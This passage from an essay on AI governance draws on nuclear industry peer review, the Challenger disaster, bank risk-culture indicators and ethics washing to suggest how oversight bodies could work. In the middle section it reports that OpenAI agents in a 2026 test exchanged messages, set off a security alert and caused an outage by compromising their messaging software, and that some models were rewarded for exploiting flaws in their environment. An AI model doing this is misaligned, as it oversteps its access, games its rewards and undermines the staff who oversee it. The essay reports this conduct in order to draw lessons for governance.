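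AI developers share the nuclear operators' main motive, because a disaster at one company could bring strict rules for all. But in the 1980s most nuclear operators were regional monopolies that lost nothing by teaching one another. AI developers compete, and an engineer from Google who spent two weeks watching Anthropic train a model would learn valuable secrets. Reactors also change slowly, so a reviewer's experience stays relevant for years, while a new AI model may behave differently from the last one. INPO has also always had a regulator behind it that can close a plant.

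The comparison works better for organisations that use AI. Hospitals in different cities have few secrets to keep from one another, and many buy the same software. A visiting nurse who asks why staff on a ward close alerts so quickly may get a more honest answer than the ward's own managers would.

### How NASA came to accept a known fault

Staff can also stop reporting a problem because they no longer see it as one. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets.

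Engineers had known about damage to these seals since the shuttle's second flight in 1981. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how they came to accept it. The design did not allow for any damage. When some appeared, engineers analysed it, concluded that the joint had enough safety margin and approved the next flight. That flight returned safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. On the eve of the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled them.

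Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed the rules. They had held a formal review each time before accepting damage, so more reviews of the same kind would not have helped.

Something similar happened at OpenAI, where staff noticed the agents' messages in May 2026 and let the test continue after the security alert in June. In early July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents caused an outage by compromising the software they had used to exchange messages. Training may have worsened the problem, because some models received rewards after exploiting flaws in their environment.

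But these events took about two months, compared with more than four years at NASA. OpenAI's staff may have failed to connect the signs, and there is no public evidence that they formally reviewed the behaviour and accepted it, as NASA did. NASA's engineers could also compare the damage to the same joint after every flight, while an AI developer often has a new model by the time an odd behaviour recurs. The new model may be better at exploiting whatever the staff have learned to tolerate.

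A governing body can make it harder for people to drift into tolerating unexplained behaviour. It could require whoever accepts such a behaviour to write down why, what would change their mind and when the acceptance expires. If the behaviour recurs, someone more senior would have to decide whether to accept it, judging it against the original requirement rather than an earlier exception.

### Four signs of risk culture

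Risk culture is the shared habits that determine how people notice, report and act on risk. Bank supervisors have tried to inspect it. In 2014, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries, published guidance built on four indicators: tone from the top, accountability, effective communication and challenge, and incentives. The Board warned supervisors to consider the indicators together and not to treat them as a checklist. The table lists possible ways for an AI oversight body to observe each indicator.

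| Indicator | What the body could observe | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Tone from the top | Launches that executives delayed, and money they spent, because of a safety finding | Executives praise safety in speeches but have never delayed anything |
| Accountability | The share of problems reported by the team that caused them | Auditors or customers find most problems first |
| Open challenge | Objections in meeting records, and the time each warning waits for a written answer | Every decision is unanimous, or the answer to a warning is a launch date |
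| Incentives | Promotions and bonuses of people who delayed a product, compared with those who released on time | People who raise problems tend to leave |

The number of reports means little by itself. In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson expected better-led nursing teams to make fewer medication errors, but found that they had more on record. Nurses on those teams were probably more willing to admit mistakes. A governing body that rewards wards for low numbers would therefore reward staff for not reporting errors.

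The body can estimate how many problems go unreported by checking reports against an independent count. Suppose staff at the hospital group report 30 problems with the sepsis tool in a quarter. The quality office searches patient records without looking at these reports and finds 20 problems, 12 of which staff had also reported. This suggests that staff report about 12 in 20, or 60%, of all problems. The total would then be about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. Staff and the quality office found 38 different problems between them, which would leave about 12 that neither found.

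The method assumes that the two searches are independent. In practice, both are more likely to find the obvious problems, so the true total is probably higher. The numbers are also small, so the 95% interval around that 60% runs from about 39% to 78%, and the committee could learn almost nothing from a change of ten percentage points between one quarter and the next.

People can manipulate these indicators too. A team that knows the committee is counting can report dozens of trivial faults, and a manager can arrange for someone to object in every meeting. So the body should read some of the reports and privately ask a few people what happened the last time they raised a problem.

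### Are governing bodies ethics washing?

Critics have long accused technology companies of "ethics washing". Ali and colleagues quote a definition of the term: "fabricating or exaggerating a company's interest in equitable AI". In the critics' view, a company sets up a board to impress the public and regulators, then carries on as before.

The charge can fit even a sincere company. Sociologists use the term decoupling for a gap between what an organisation says and what it achieves. Staff may ignore a policy, or they may follow it faithfully with little effect on the outcome. An example of the second kind could be a well-meaning review committee that carefully examines every product a week before launch, when nobody can change it. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey of algorithm auditors, 80% of whom had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

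A weak body can be worse than none. It lends its members' reputations to the company, and it gives managers somewhere to send complaints that they don't intend to address.

One reply to the charge of ethics-washing is that even a weak body gives staff some leverage with managers, who can treat one engineer's objection as an opinion but have to explain why they are ignoring a committee's advice. Ali and colleagues consider the charge too simple because the staff they interviewed sometimes got products changed, though inconsistently and mostly through personal relationships. Axon's advisory board kept facial recognition off body cameras even though it had no power to forbid it.

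Both sides have evidence, so the charge has to be tested separately for each body. The most telling test is whether the body has ever changed a decision when doing so required a real sacrifice from the company. Axon's board passed this test in 2019 but failed it in 2022. Google's council closed before it could be tested. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra would pass, although the company made it while much of the world was watching and may find the next such decision harder.

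An oversight body's power also depends on someone being able to see when managers ignore it. When Axon's members resigned, they could cite an 8 to 4 vote, and the public understood at once what the company had done. The two OpenAI employees had only their emails, which became public after the attack they might have helped to prevent. The easiest way to improve a weak body is therefore to require managers to answer its advice in writing, with a copy to the directors. The company would still make every decision, so refusing this rule would make the charge of ethics washing much easier to believe.
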